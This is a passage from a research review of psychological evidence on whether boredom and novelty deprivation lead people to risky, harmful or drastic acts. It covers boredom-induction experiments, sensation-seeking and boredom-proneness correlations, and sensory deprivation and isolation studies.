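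Two minutes into the video, participants could start clicking on pictures. Clicking an animal had no effect on anyone. Clicking a money symbol raised or lowered another participant's pay, depending on the condition. Each click cost 10 pence from a 50-pence bonus, so the maximum was five clicks, and people could keep the whole bonus by doing nothing. The stone video worked, because its viewers rated their boredom at about 4 out of 5, compared with 2 for the magicians. But it barely changed what they did:

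| Options besides doing nothing | All clicks: bored / less bored | Helpful clicks: bored / less bored | Harmful clicks: bored / less bored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals or helping | 1.53 / 1.58 | 1.02 / 0.97 | not available |
| Animals, helping or harming | 1.74 / 1.54 | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.21 / 0.25 |
| Animals or harming | 1.19 / 0.98 | not available | 0.39 / 0.36 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Bored people clicked slightly more in total in two of the three conditions, so boredom may slightly increase activity in general. The evidence against a special effect on harm is stronger. When people could harm but not help, the difference was only 0.02 in Cohen's d. With 1,166 people in that condition, the margin of error is about ±0.11, so an effect as large as the earlier 0.2 is unlikely in this setting.

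Müller-Boysen and colleagues also measured a general antisocial tendency that includes traits such as sadism and narcissism. It did not significantly change the effect of boredom in the main analysis, but it did when the researchers included everyone who finished, even people who had failed attention checks or admitted to being distracted. In this larger sample, boredom seemed to make highly antisocial people more harmful in the condition with animals or harming, but not when helping was also available. Pfattheicher and colleagues had found the opposite, that sadism mattered only when people could help. The two studies measured personality differently, but the contradiction makes it risky to rely on either pattern.

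The null result has several possible explanations. Participants had to pay for every click, whereas harming was free in the earlier studies that reported effects of 0.2. They also knew the video would end after five minutes. Müller-Boysen and colleagues point out that studies finding impulsive, self-harming or sadistic behaviour often bored people for 15 to 60 minutes. Their own participants regularly did dull online tasks for money and scored unusually low on the antisocial measure.

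They also found that boredom made people want more control over what happened next, and that those who wanted more control clicked more on both helpful and harmful options when both were available. These links are correlational, so a loss of control may not have caused the clicking. Müller-Boysen and colleagues suggest that some bored people may have regained a sense of control by deliberately keeping their money. If so, boredom could have pushed different people in opposite directions, leaving little overall effect.

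### Risky gambles

*Does boredom affect economic risk preferences?* (Pirla and Navarro-Martinez, 2022) illustrates the common belief that boredom leads people to take risks with the story of a Russian man who stole an armoured vehicle from a driving school in 2018, destroyed a car with it and crashed into a liquor store. He told local reporters that he was "just bored". Several teams have tested this belief with gambles, which make it easier to measure how much risk people take.

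In *Risk-Taking Increases Under Boredom*, Kılıç, van Tilburg and Igou found that people gamble more when they feel more bored. They had 108 people choose 24 times between a sure sum of imaginary money and a 50% chance of twice as much. Each choice in the analysis had a boredom rating from 1 to 7. For every extra point of boredom, the odds of choosing the gamble were 9% higher. At that rate, someone who gambled 40% of the time at a boredom rating of 1 would gamble about 42% of the time at 2 and about 53% at 7.

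Kılıç and colleagues found a similar increase of 7% per point among 229 people who chose between pairs of spinning wheels. One participant won real money. People with high self-control usually gambled less, but this difference shrank as boredom rose.

Neither study randomly assigned people to be bored or not. People became bored while making repetitive choices, and they may also have become tired or careless. Carelessness can look like a taste for risk, because most people prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average payoff, so someone who starts choosing at random will choose more gambles. In the study with the wheels, people's ratings of their own attention did not explain the result, but a single rating is a rough measure.

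Pirla and Navarro-Martinez discuss two other studies with positive results, Miao and colleagues (2020) and Bench and colleagues (2021), which both concluded that boredom makes people less averse to risk. The effect in Bench's study was 0.77 on a measure similar to Cohen's d, roughly ten times the average effect of specific emotions on risk-taking in a recent meta-analysis. Pirla and Navarro-Martinez are sceptical of such a large effect. The experiments that manipulated boredom in this literature averaged about 140 people, and some of their tasks did not give people clear probabilities.

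Bench and colleagues used a task in which people inflate a simulated balloon for money without knowing when it will burst. An extra pump is risky, but it also shows whether the balloon will hold. Boredom might therefore make people keep pumping out of curiosity, even if it doesn't change their willingness to take a known risk. That possibility matters for drastic novelty because acts that nobody has tried usually have unknown odds.

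Pirla and Navarro-Martinez ran four experiments with 1,384 people, using known odds and random assignment. In the first three, people chose how much of a dollar or pound to put into a lottery and kept the rest. The lottery paid 2.5 times the stake half the time and nothing otherwise, so it returned 1.25 times the stake on average.

In the first experiment, 190 people either watched a nature documentary or spent five minutes checking whether each digit on a screen matched the one before. The digit checkers, who were the bored group, invested 51 cents on average, and the documentary watchers invested 55. In the second, 522 people copied either one or five references from the literature on construction materials. Those who copied five invested 63 cents, and those who copied one invested 65. In the third, 418 people invested imaginary money: 61 pence after a monotonous video about office supplies,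 63 after copying references and 64 after the documentary. None of the differences was significant, and in every experiment the bored people invested slightly less, meaning they took slightly less risk.

A non-significant result can mean that an experiment was too small, so Pirla and Navarro-Martinez tested whether their data could rule out an increase of at least 0.2 in Cohen's d, which is about 6 cents in the second experiment. Three of the experiments ruled it out. The fourth, in which 254 students each made 40 choices between safer and riskier lotteries, was less precise and ruled out only increases of 0.35 or more. The bored students chose the riskier lottery 50% of the time and the others 49%.

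In the first of these experiments, the groups differed by less than one point on a boredom scale from 0 to 8, although the researchers measured boredom only after the lottery had given people something else to do. The differences were large in the third and fourth, but in all the experiments the boring tasks were short and the stakes low. Even so, random assignment and larger samples make this the stronger evidence on gambles with known odds, and it suggests that a few minutes of boredom does not make people take more risk.

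### Options, prices and time

The studies disagree partly because they gave people different options. Nederkoorn's students could interrupt an hour of table tennis only with shocks, and Pfattheicher and colleagues found the broadest increase in cruelty when people had no alternative.

But harmless options don't always remove the effect. Bench and Lench's bored participants still leaned toward unpleasant pictures when new neutral ones were available. At Maastricht University, some students had to type the same word for 15 minutes. They played themselves a recording of a screaming pig more often than students with less monotonous writing tasks did, even though another button played birdsong. Boredom increased their use of the birdsong even more. They may have used both sounds for variety, since a single pleasant sound soon becomes familiar.

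The available options also don't explain why Müller-Boysen and colleagues found little extra activity of any kind. Their participants could always click on animals, which hurt nobody. If boredom makes people want to do almost anything, those clicks should have increased. The price of clicking and the short wait are more plausible explanations. Nobody has separated their effects, because the experiments that found larger effects generally differed from this one in both price and wait.

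With gambles, it matters whether the risky option is less boring than the safe one. Participants in Pirla and Navarro-Martinez's study typed two numbers whether they invested everything or nothing, so the lottery offered little extra stimulation. The result is weak evidence about how a bored person would respond to a more stimulating risk, such as driving a fast car, but it counts against the idea that boredom makes people careless about losses in general.

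If a 10-pence charge did stop bored people from clicking, this supports the hopeful argument that disincentives will restrain a bored agent. But those participants paid the charge themselves. Boredom made Pfattheicher's participants more willing to destroy another person's pay, and that person bore the whole loss.

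## Do boredom-prone people and sensation seekers take more risks in life?

Experiments that induce boredom last from a few minutes to an hour, and few let participants do lasting harm. Outside the laboratory, some people are bored for much of their lives, and they are free to drive, drink and gamble as they choose. If boredom pushes people toward drastic novelty, these people should take more risks than others. Psychologists usually test this by comparing people's scores on personality questionnaires with the risks they take, which lets them study behaviour too dangerous to allow in an experiment. But researchers can't assign personalities at random, so any correlation they find could have several causes.

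### Measuring the two traits

The Boredom Proneness Scale, which Farmer and Sundberg published in 1986, has 28 items about boredom in everyday life. Muris, Otgaar and Donkers (2026) explain in *The Boredom-ADHD Nexus* that the scale measures more than one thing. Researchers most often find two components. One is difficulty keeping oneself interested, which goes with a listless kind of boredom, and the other is a strong need for excitement and change from outside, which goes with a restless kind.

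Many recent studies use an eight-item short form of the Boredom Proneness Scale. People rate statements such as "I find it hard to entertain myself" from 1 to 7, and their score is the average rating. Another statement, "Much of the time, I just sit around doing nothing", is unlikely to describe a thrill-seeker. A high score means that a person often fails to become engaged, whether or not they crave excitement.

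*Impulsivity, Sensation Seeking, and Risk-Taking Behaviors* describes a version of Marvin Zuckerman's Sensation Seeking Scale with 40 items in four groups of ten, which gives a total between 0 and 40. Maples-Keller, Berke and colleagues (2016), in *A Review of Sensation Seeking and Its Empirical Correlates*, summarise the four groups:

- Thrill and adventure seeking is the desire for physical activities with unusual sensations.
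- Experience seeking is the desire for new experiences through things like music, travel and an unconventional way of life.
- Disinhibition is the search for excitement through parties, sex and alcohol.
- Boredom susceptibility is a dislike of sameness and routine.

The name of the last group, boredom susceptibility, is confusing because the trait correlates only modestly with boredom proneness. According to Muris and colleagues, boredom proneness is more closely related to emotional difficulties, avoidance and poor attention, and boredom susceptibility to impulsive action and risk-taking. A study that uses Zuckerman's items to measure boredom may therefore be measuring sensation seeking.

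Boredom-prone people also tend to report more sensation seeking. Linking sensation seeking to risk is somewhat circular, though, because the trait includes a willingness to take risks. For example, if people who say they want to skydive do it more often, we don't learn much about why.

### What sensation seekers do

Maples-Keller and colleagues report these correlations between sensation seeking and dangerous or antisocial behaviour:

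| Behaviour | Correlation | High scorers who are also in the upper half for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Risky driving | 0.30 to 0.40 | 60–63% |
| Risky sex | 0.15 to 0.19 | 55–56% |
| Antisocial behaviour | 0.14 | 54% |
| Pathological gambling | −0.03 to 0.17 | 49–55% |

The last column converts each correlation into a percentage, assuming scores follow a bell curve. "High scorers" are the half of people who score highest on sensation seeking, so the figure would be 50% if the trait made no difference.

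The figure for driving comes from a 1997 review of 40 studies and covers acts such as drink-driving and going far over the speed limit. These acts can kill people, so they count as drastic even if the driver has done them many times. The figures for sex and antisocial behaviour come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The two gambling figures come from a single study that measured sensation seeking in different ways. For aggression, one meta-analysis found a small effect and another found none.

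Sensation seekers also do dangerous things that benefit others. Gomà-i-Freixanet compared ordinary people with prisoners, people who played risky sports, and people such as firefighters who took risks to help others. Thrill and adventure seeking was the only measure that distinguished the ordinary people from all three groups of risk-takers. In a 2008 survey of 28,546 active-duty members of the US armed forces, 78% counted as high sensation seekers, and within this group the trait was linked to drinking, smoking, drug use and accidents at work. Sensation seeking is also linked to volunteering and a liking for abstract art. An appetite for intensity makes some dangerous acts more likely, but people can also satisfy it by fighting fires or looking at art.

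Most of this evidence is self-reported, but the balloon task that Bench and colleagues used, in which people lose a balloon's earnings if it bursts, measures behaviour directly. *Risky decision-making in the balloon analogue risk task* cites a meta-analysis by Lauriola and colleagues that found small to moderate effects of sensation seeking on risk-taking in this task. In the paper's own experiment, people who scored higher on thrill and adventure seeking burst more balloons when the chance of a burst was only 1 in 64. Most of the other personality measures showed little relationship with risk.

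### What boredom-prone people do

Boredom proneness has a worse reputation than sensation seeking. *Boredom proneness is associated with noisy decision-making, not risk-taking* (Yakobi and Danckert, 2021) lists links between boredom proneness and binge drinking, drug use, pathological gambling, using a phone while driving, and breaking COVID-19 social distancing rules. *The development of the Metacognitions About Boredom Scale (MABS)* reports that pathological gamblers are more boredom-prone than people who don't gamble. In the first of three studies, Kılıç and colleagues found that boredom-prone people reported taking more risks with money, ethics, recreation, and health or safety.

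Yakobi and Danckert don't say how strong these links are, and they note that the evidence comes from self-reports. Some of the behaviour may also have little to do with novelty. During a lockdown, for example, a bored person might break the rules to visit a friend they normally see every week. The visit could endanger other people, but it would be a familiar activity.

Researchers have better estimates for problematic technology use, meaning phone, internet or social media use that people struggle to control and that interferes with their lives. *Connected by Boredom* (Tagliaferri, Martí-Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies of how it relates to boredom proneness. In 2026 several of the same researchers pooled 25 studies, with 15,152 people, and found an average correlation of 0.38. Results varied so much that they would expect a new study to find a correlation anywhere between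 0.10 and 0.60.

This correlation is about as large as the one between sensation seeking and risky driving, but the behaviour is repetitive and usually mild. Fourteen of the 25 studies concerned smartphones. Someone who picks up a phone for the fiftieth time in a day may see a new video, but the activity is familiar and the person can put the phone down again. Compulsive use can still cause harm, such as lost sleep or poor schoolwork, but the harm builds up over many uses rather than coming from a single extreme act.

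Another meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.34 between boredom and problematic use of digital media, but only 0.08 between boredom and use in general. Bored people apparently don't use their devices much more than others do, but they have more trouble controlling that use.

Ordinary responses to boredom are also mild. Muris and colleagues describe a survey of 170 college students, who reported being bored about once a day on average, and some said up to ten times. The students dealt with it by reading, daydreaming, seeing friends, watching television, exercising or trying something new.

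### Risk or noise?

As in the gambling experiments on bored people, carelessness could pass for a taste for risk in boredom-prone people. Suppose a woman picks the riskier of two gambles 30% of the time when she is paying attention. If she stops paying attention on half the trials and chooses at random, her overall rate is

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 40%.

Inattention can make a bored person's choices more random. If she usually avoids risky gambles, she will then look more willing to take risks, even though her preferences have not changed. If she normally picks the risky gamble 70% of the time, inattention might reduce her rate to 60%, and she would look more cautious. Yakobi and Danckert call this noisy decision-making. They point out that in an experiment by Miao and colleagues, people chose the risky option 40% of the time when less bored and 51% when more bored, which is close to a coin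 toss. Another experiment by Miao's team did not fit this pattern, but it did not pay people according to their results.

In their own first study, Yakobi and Danckert gave 86 students 100 balloons each. The students chose the number of pumps in advance with a slider, so choosing fewer pumps did not finish the task sooner. Each balloon was equally likely to burst at any number from 1 to 128. Always choosing 64 pumps would have burst about half the balloons and earned the best possible average, about 32 points per balloon. The correlation between boredom proneness and the number of pumps was only 0.12, which was not significant. But with 86 people, the true correlation could be from about −0.09 to 0.32, so this study cannot exclude a modest taste for risk among boredom-prone people.

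The researchers also recorded the students' brain activity. One brain response to the outcome of each balloon was weaker in the more boredom-prone students, which may mean that they paid less attention to the results. That correlation was −0.22 and only just significant, and another brain response to feedback was not significantly related to boredom proneness.

Their second study tested the idea of noise more directly. In an online task, 404 people chose repeatedly between two gambles whose payoffs they had to learn by experience. Boredom-prone people switched between the gambles more often but did not choose the riskier one more often, and a new sample showed the same result. In a further study, which used the Iowa Gambling Task, people drew cards from decks with different gains and losses. Boredom-prone people again switched more, and they also responded less to feedback.

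The switching doesn't look like a search for information, because people in the online task saw what both gambles paid on every trial. They might have switched for variety, much as Seiler's participants preferred the button with changing pictures. If so, they were alternating between two familiar options rather than moving on to more extreme ones. The weaker response to feedback fits carelessness better than a desire for variety, but both explanations could be partly true.

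Choosing at random can still be dangerous. If one of ten available acts is irreversible, someone choosing at random has a 65% chance of doing it at least once in ten choices. People can learn to avoid an act if they dislike its consequences, but they learn this too late if the act is irreversible.

### Climbers and gamers

Wolff, Bieleke and Keller (2022), in *Boredom Proneness Predicts Self-Assessed Decision Errors in Sports*, studied 330 climbers, 83 snowboarders and 523 competitive video gamers. The gamers were the most boredom-prone, with an average score of 3.29 out of 7, compared with 2.84 for climbers and 2.15 for snowboarders. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. If boredom drove people to danger, the climbers and snowboarders should have scored higher than the gamers.

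Maples-Keller and colleagues report that rock climbing and downhill skiing are associated with high sensation seeking, and that climbers on a 1985 Everest expedition scored higher on it than other elite climbers. People drawn to mountains thus tend to want strong sensations without being especially prone to boredom. But Wolff's study had no comparison group of non-athletes, so the climbers may be ordinary in how easily they get bored and the gamers unusual. The study also can't show whether extreme sports attract people who are rarely bored or a demanding hobby keeps them from getting bored.

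Boredom proneness was unrelated to the athletes' performance on the balloon task or to their general willingness to take risks. The standardised slope for the number of pumps was 0.02, on a scale similar to a correlation. With more than 900 people, the margin of error is about ±0.06, so the study rules out even the modest relationship that Yakobi and Danckert's smaller study left open. But the athletes had to click once for every pump, so the boredom-prone may have stopped early out of tedium, which would hide any taste for risk.

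Boredom-prone athletes did report taking more risks within their own sports. They were more likely to say that others would call their style risky (slope of 0.12). The climbers and snowboarders also imagined a move that might injure them, either skipping a hold or trying a new jump. The more boredom-prone they were, the less certain of success they needed to be before trying it.

Wolff and colleagues attribute this to poor decisions, because boredom-prone athletes also regretted being too passive, which a taste for risk alone would not explain. The injury scenario is harder to interpret. Its answer scale had "50/50" in the middle, so careless answers would tend toward the middle and look like a lower standard of safety. But the athletes may have answered carefully, in which case boredom-prone climbers do accept more danger.

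### Other explanations for the correlations

Self-control is the most obvious alternative to boredom as a cause. *Boredom is the root of all evil—or is it?* cites correlations of −0.61 to −0.74 between boredom proneness and self-control. Suppose that the correlation is −0.65, and that self-control has a correlation of −0.50 with problematic phone use. The correlation between boredom proneness and phone use among people with equal self-control would then be

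(0.38 − 0.65 × 0.50) ÷ √((1 − 0.65²)(1 − 0.50²)) = 0.08.

The −0.50 is only an illustration, but it shows how self-control could account for most of the observed 0.38. Adjusting for self-control can also remove part of boredom's own effect, if years of boredom wear down a person's self-control.

The same paper reports a survey of 636 people that separated boredom proneness from the urge to escape boredom, which it measured with statements such as "I'll do anything to avoid feeling bored". Boredom-prone people reported more harmful and fewer beneficial ways of dealing with boredom, but their urge to escape it was only slightly stronger. People with a strong urge to escape reported more of both kinds of response. The same was broadly true of the specific behaviours surveyed, which included gambling, dangerous driving, exercise and reading. The results are correlational and self-reported, but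 they fit theories in which boredom pushes people to act without determining what they do. The bad outcomes seem to occur mainly among people who handle boredom badly.

Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) may also contribute to both boredom and risk-taking, since impulsivity is one of its symptoms. Across 18 studies with 22,365 people, Muris and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between boredom and ADHD. Overlap between the boredom and ADHD questionnaires is unlikely to explain all of this correlation, because the short boredom scale has no questions about attention. In one study, 30 children and adolescents with ADHD became less prone to boredom while taking methylphenidate, a stimulant medicine, and more prone to it again after they stopped. Their ADHD symptoms changed in parallel. This suggests that whatever causes the symptoms also causes some of the boredom, though the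 study was small and needs repeating.

Bad habits might also cause boredom proneness. Of the 28 studies that Tagliaferri and colleagues reviewed, only one followed people over time, and many did not adequately control for other causes. Chen and Xu (2026), in *Reciprocal relationship between boredom proneness and problematic social media use*, surveyed 2,163 Chinese adolescents up to four times between 2020 and 2022. They compared each adolescent with his or her own usual level, which removes stable differences between people.

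In all three intervals between surveys, adolescents who had more trouble than usual with social media tended to be more boredom-prone than usual at the next survey. Being more boredom-prone than usual predicted later trouble with social media in only the first interval. Chen and Xu also cite an earlier study in which phone addiction predicted later boredom proneness more strongly than the reverse.

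The effects were small, and all four surveys took place during the pandemic. A change in circumstances, such as isolation, could have affected social media use first and boredom later. Even so, the order of events fits poorly with the assumption that a boredom-prone personality comes first and bad habits follow. It is also consistent with a cycle in which constant stimulation makes quieter activities harder to enjoy, as Trudel's idea of a rising standard for engagement would predict.

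### Change with age

On average, sensation seeking declines after the mid-teens, whereas it might be expected to keep rising if each thrill meant the next had to be stronger. Maples-Keller and colleagues cite a study of 935 people in which sensation seeking increased between the ages of 10 and 15 and declined afterwards. An older study of twins found a steady decline with age. Boredom proneness was also lower among the older athletes in Wolff's study.

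Averages can hide people who escalate, because some people's sensation-seeking scores stay high or low over the years while others' change. In a study of 2,562 pairs of siblings, genetic differences accounted for more than 80% of the variation in how sensation seeking changed during early adolescence, so development seems to matter a good deal. The scores also measure what people want rather than how dangerous their activities become. A climber whose appetite for thrills stays the same may still try harder routes every year, perhaps because she has become more skilled and the old ones no longer frighten her.

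Escalation is clearer in gambling. Some pathological gamblers keep betting after a run of losses, often with larger stakes, and larger bets go with bigger increases in heart rate. But sensation seeking does not seem to distinguish these gamblers from others. Online poker players have high sensation-seeking scores, and those with a gambling problem score no higher than those without one.

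## What do people do when they are deprived of novelty for days or months?

In 1951 psychologists began shutting volunteers alone in featureless rooms, in some cases for two weeks, and recording what they asked for. Because the psychologists assigned people to these conditions, the experiments can test whether a shortage of novelty changes behaviour, which surveys of boredom-prone people can't do.

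Deprivation experiments help show whether the curiosity drive builds up like hunger. Someone who has missed lunch may refuse a dish she dislikes, but after three days without food she will eat almost anything. If curiosity works the same way, longer deprivation should make people seek new experiences more strongly and less selectively. They wouldn't necessarily seek extreme experiences, just as a starving person doesn't particularly want strongly flavored food.

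*Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada* (Zubek, 1972), a review of the laboratory research, describes two main methods. Sensory deprivation reduces light, sound and touch as far as possible, usually in a dark, soundproof room. Perceptual deprivation leaves plenty of light and sound but removes their pattern, so that people see a blank glow and hear a steady hum. Both methods remove almost everything new, but they also remove company, freedom of movement and control over the day, which makes the results harder to interpret.

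### The McGill cubicle

The research began at McGill University in Montreal, where Bexton, Heron and Scott published the first results in 1954. They wanted to understand brainwashing and why people who watch a radar screen for hours miss things. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* describes the set-up. Students earned $20 a day for lying on a soft bed in a soundproofed cubicle. They wore cardboard gauntlets over thick gloves, and translucent goggles that let them see only a foggy glow.

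Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, points out that the $20 a day students were paid was far more than they could earn elsewhere. They were content for perhaps four to eight hours, then became increasingly unhappy and wanted stimulation of almost any kind. In an early trial, some students could ask to hear a talk on the dangers of alcohol, written for six-year-olds. A student might request it 15 to 20 times in 30 hours. Others asked repeatedly for an old stock-market report.

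Between interruptions, the students squirmed, whistled, sang and talked to themselves. According to Time, they were glad when someone asked them to do mental arithmetic over the intercom. Some lasted six days and others quit after one. One student who badly needed money gave up his $20 a day for a hard labour job that paid $7 or $8.

The repeated requests for the alcohol talk are strong evidence of a need. The students seem to have wanted stimulation, whether or not it was familiar, or perhaps just the sound of a voice. They probably weren't seeking novelty, because the talk was new only the first time, and local satiation should have ended the interest of a student who wanted something new long before the fifteenth hearing.

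The aftermath of isolation also fits poorly with the idea that curiosity works like hunger. People who have gone without food eat eagerly when they can, but these students reported that their motivation to study was disturbed for 24 hours or more after they came out. Hebb adds that they looked forward to the tests they took during isolation but tended to find them tiring.

### Longer deprivation

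Zubek reports that the McGill students asked for more of the dull recordings in the second half of their stay than in the first. A growing need would produce this increase, but so could more time awake. Potter (1970) recorded the brain waves of eight people during four or seven days of perceptual deprivation. They slept much more than usual at first, and their sleep returned to normal by about the fourth day. If a student slept for 14 hours on his first day and 8 hours on a later one, his waking hours would rise from 10 to 16, so he could make 60% more requests without wanting the recordings any more than before.

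*Stimulation Seeking Throughout Seven Days of Sensory Deprivation* avoided most of this problem by offering the recordings for a fixed hour. In this study, 40 US Navy volunteers lived alone in small, dark, quiet rooms. A comparison group of 20 volunteers lived in the laboratory with lights, recreational materials and a fellow volunteer to talk to by intercom. On days 1, 4 and 7, the men in both groups could listen to boring stock reports for up to an hour. The isolated men listened significantly more than the others on days 4 and 7, and the gap grew.

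In the Navy studies, isolated men, who had nothing else to do, became keener on the stock reports and listened for longer as the days passed. Men in the comparison groups, who had other things to do, listened for less and less time, so the gap between the groups widened. The comparison groups apparently tired of the reports, as local satiation predicts.

Nineteen of the 40 isolated men asked to leave early, compared with one of the 20 others. If isolation had made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. Zubek reports that men who listened to the recordings more on the first day were more likely to ask to leave later. If those men did go home, the later averages came from men who had tended to listen less at the start. This should have made any increase in listening look smaller, so the increase is probably real.

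Jones and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh found the clearest signs of a growing drive in a series of experiments, including one by Jones, Wilkinson and Braden in 1961. After varying periods of deprivation, people could operate a device that produced sequences of lights or sounds. They used it more often the longer they had been deprived, and the increase was linear up to at least two days.

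The Pittsburgh researchers also distinguished information from mere change. A light that alternates between red and green changes at every step, but it provides no more information once someone has noticed the pattern. An unpredictable sequence keeps providing information. Zubek reports that deprived people sought information more than complexity or fluctuation. Lights also offer no company, unlike a recorded voice, so these experiments are better evidence for a drive for information than the requests for recordings are.

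Dropout rates suggest that the need does not keep building at the same rate beyond two days. In 1964 Marvin Zuckerman, who devised the Sensation Seeking Scale, compared long experiments and found that about a third of volunteers dropped out whether the planned stay was 2, 4, 7 or 14 days. If a third of the remaining volunteers had left every two days, only 6% would have lasted 14 days, but about two-thirds did.

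People who agree to 14 days may be hardier than people who agree to two, and they can pace themselves if they know when the experiment will end. But some people seemed to find isolation hard from early on. Volunteers who, after four hours, overestimated how much time had passed, or who were very restless on the second day, were less likely to finish. Questionnaires given beforehand were less predictive, and no single trait, including sensation seeking, reliably distinguished those who finished from those who quit.

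Whether people quit also depends on what they think is acceptable. All 23 Japanese men in one experiment completed 18 hours of perceptual deprivation, and few people dropped out of later Japanese studies lasting one or two days. Zubek wonders whether fear of losing face kept them from quitting. If so, they may have felt the same need as the North Americans and put up with it.

### Any input or extreme input?

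None of these experiments offered anything dangerous or anything like the shock button that Wilson's students had during their 15 minutes alone. The deprived students asked for children's talks and stock reports because these were available. Their requests show that deprived people become less selective about dull material, but not what they would do if a painful or risky option were also available.

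Some indirect evidence counts against a preference for extremes. Jones concluded that the drive is homeostatic, because people worked to keep information at an intermediate level, and both high and low levels motivated them to act. An extremely intense or chaotic experience would overshoot that level. The student who left for hard labour gave up at least $12 a day for a change, but the change was to ordinary work.

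Hebb describes a similar preference in an experiment at a city school. Its 600 or so pupils, aged 6 to 15, were told they no longer had to do any work. Those who disturbed others had to go out and play, and well-behaved pupils could earn more work. Within a day or two, all of them found that they preferred some work to none. The pupils had not been isolated, so the experiment did not test deprivation, but it shows that people who are free to do nothing can find an ordinary task attractive.

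Deprivation can also make people more sensitive to stimulation. In one experiment, sensitivity to pain in the earlobe rose by 42% after four days of sensory deprivation. In another, sensitivity to sweet and bitter tastes rose by 36% after a day of perceptual deprivation. Duane Schultz proposed that the brain raises its own sensitivity when its surroundings vary too little. A person whose senses have become sharper needs less intense stimulation and would find a shock more painful.

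The evidence on pain is mixed, because people in a seven-day study at the University of Manitoba became less sensitive to it. They had been listening to constant white noise, and Zubek suspects that the noise dulled their pain. The other changes are the opposite of the rising standard that Trudel and colleagues proposed for boredom-prone people. After days of very little stimulation, people's standard seems to fall so far that they find an old stock report worth hearing.

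People who become less selective can be harmed by accepting poor information, even if they do nothing extreme to get it. While isolated, the McGill students heard material arguing that psychic phenomena exist, and they came out believing more strongly in ghosts, poltergeists and clairvoyance. The change was still present two weeks later. In later experiments, isolated people who heard favourable propaganda about Turks became significantly more favourable towards them. They may have paid more attention to the propaganda because they wanted anything to listen to, or isolation may have made it harder for them to think critically.

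### Expectations

Orne and Scheibe (1964) tested whether volunteers in these experiments were responding partly to what they expected to happen. They put 20 male students, one at a time, in a room for four hours. The room was well lit and had a desk, two comfortable chairs, food, water and about 2,000 sheets of numbers that the students could add up. They could walk about and hear cars, voices and birdsong.

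Ten of the students were given hints that something alarming might happen. The experimenter wore a white coat and asked about dizziness and fainting. A tray labeled "Emergency Tray" held drugs and instruments, the students signed a forbidding release form, and the room had a red alarm button. The other ten met an experimenter in ordinary clothes, who told them that they were the comparison group for a deprivation experiment. They only had to knock on the window to get out.

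On 13 of 14 measures of perception and thinking, the students who expected trouble did worse or changed more in the direction that earlier deprivation studies had found. Six of the differences were significant at the 10% level, where one or two would be expected by chance. These students also became markedly restless after the first hour. They did fewer sums, and some exercised or inspected the room closely. The others alternated between resting and adding numbers, and most seemed relaxed.

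The groups had the same room and the same dull task, so expectation alone can make people restless. This weakens the claim that the McGill students were restless only because they lacked stimulation. But Orne and Scheibe did not deprive anyone of sensory input, and they say their data are not evidence about its effects. They also didn't measure requests for recordings or lights. Expectation could have contributed to those requests, since an isolated man who is offered a recording may guess that the researchers expect him to want it. It is a weaker explanation for why people in Pittsburgh responded more to information than to other kinds of change.

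The Navy and Pittsburgh experiments both supported the McGill finding that deprived people seek stimulation. Other early findings have held up less well. The McGill students reported that, when they came out of isolation, walls bent and people changed size, but no later laboratory confirmed such profound changes, even after 14 days. The students also had hallucinations during isolation, including a procession of squirrels carrying sacks across snow, but another experiment found that warning people about hallucinations affected how often they had them.

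Peter Suedfeld, who had worked on some of the early experiments, later argued that reduced stimulation, which he preferred to call "restricted environmental stimulation" (REST), can be pleasant and useful. He used a day in a dark, quiet room to help smokers quit. Other people pay to float in warm salt water for an hour. *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues* (Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill, 1991) re-examined Orne and Scheibe's findings because REST had come to be widely regarded as beneficial.

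These pleasant experiences don't rule out a need for stimulation. The McGill students were also content for the first few hours. Someone who has had a busy week may begin above her preferred level of stimulation, so an hour in a tank brings her closer to it. She also chose to be there and knows when it will end. Few people can bear immersion in water for long, but volunteers in an Australian experiment managed to stay in when researchers told them how much time had passed.

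### Company, confinement and movement

*Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966) reports that the effects of four days in the dark seem to depend on many conditions besides isolation. Later experiments separated some of these conditions. In 1968 Zuckerman's team compared sensory restriction, social isolation and confinement over eight hours, and found that confinement was stressful even for people who still had company and ordinary things to see and hear.

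Human contact seems to matter over longer periods. Soviet researchers isolated people for 15 days and measured certain hormone by-products that can rise with stress. The levels rose in people who had no contact with anyone, but not in experiments that allowed some communication with the researchers. Deprived people may therefore ask for a recording because they miss human contact, which would not be a reason for an agent that wanted only information.

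People also miss being able to move. *Sensory Deprivation*, a review that covers explorers and prisoners as well as laboratory volunteers, lists an intense desire for bodily motion alongside the desire for outside stimuli. When volunteers in Manitoba exercised during a week of perceptual deprivation, almost all of the usual problems with thinking and coordination disappeared. Since the exercises offered little novelty, much of the mental decline that researchers had blamed on the lack of stimulation may have come from lying still.

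Exercise did not reduce the number of people who quit, though, and it made no difference whether researchers used darkness and silence or a constant glow and hum. Something common to all these versions, possibly confinement, made a third of the volunteers leave. In experiments where people could press a button to shorten their stay, they pressed more when each press took off more time. Some of the apparent wish for novelty could therefore be a wish to get out.

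### Months with the same few people

In 2010 six men entered a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow to simulate a flight to Mars and back. They stayed for 520 days, with food, work and one another's company but very little change of scene. They wore wrist monitors that tracked their movements. *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis* (Mathias Basner and colleagues, 2013) reports that over the mission the men moved less while awake and spent more time sleeping and resting.

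If an unmet wish for novelty always made people more active, these men should have become more active. But the simulation had only six participants, who lived in cramped quarters under artificial light. Most of them also had trouble with sleep or alertness at some point, which could have made them less active however much they wanted novelty.

Crews who spend the winter in Antarctica show a similar decline. In *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica*, Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith (2018) followed two crews, 27 people in all, through about ten months each at Concordia, a research station on the high inland ice. The crews used several coping strategies least around midwinter, including solving problems, avoiding them and distracting themselves. Sandal and colleagues suggest that people enter a kind of psychological hibernation, which may protect them from stress.

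The drop in distraction is the most relevant finding, because distraction is an easy remedy for monotony and by midwinter the crews had gone months without new people or places. But Concordia is also dark for about three months of the year and has thin air. The darkness or the thin air could make people tired and listless without affecting their interest in new things.

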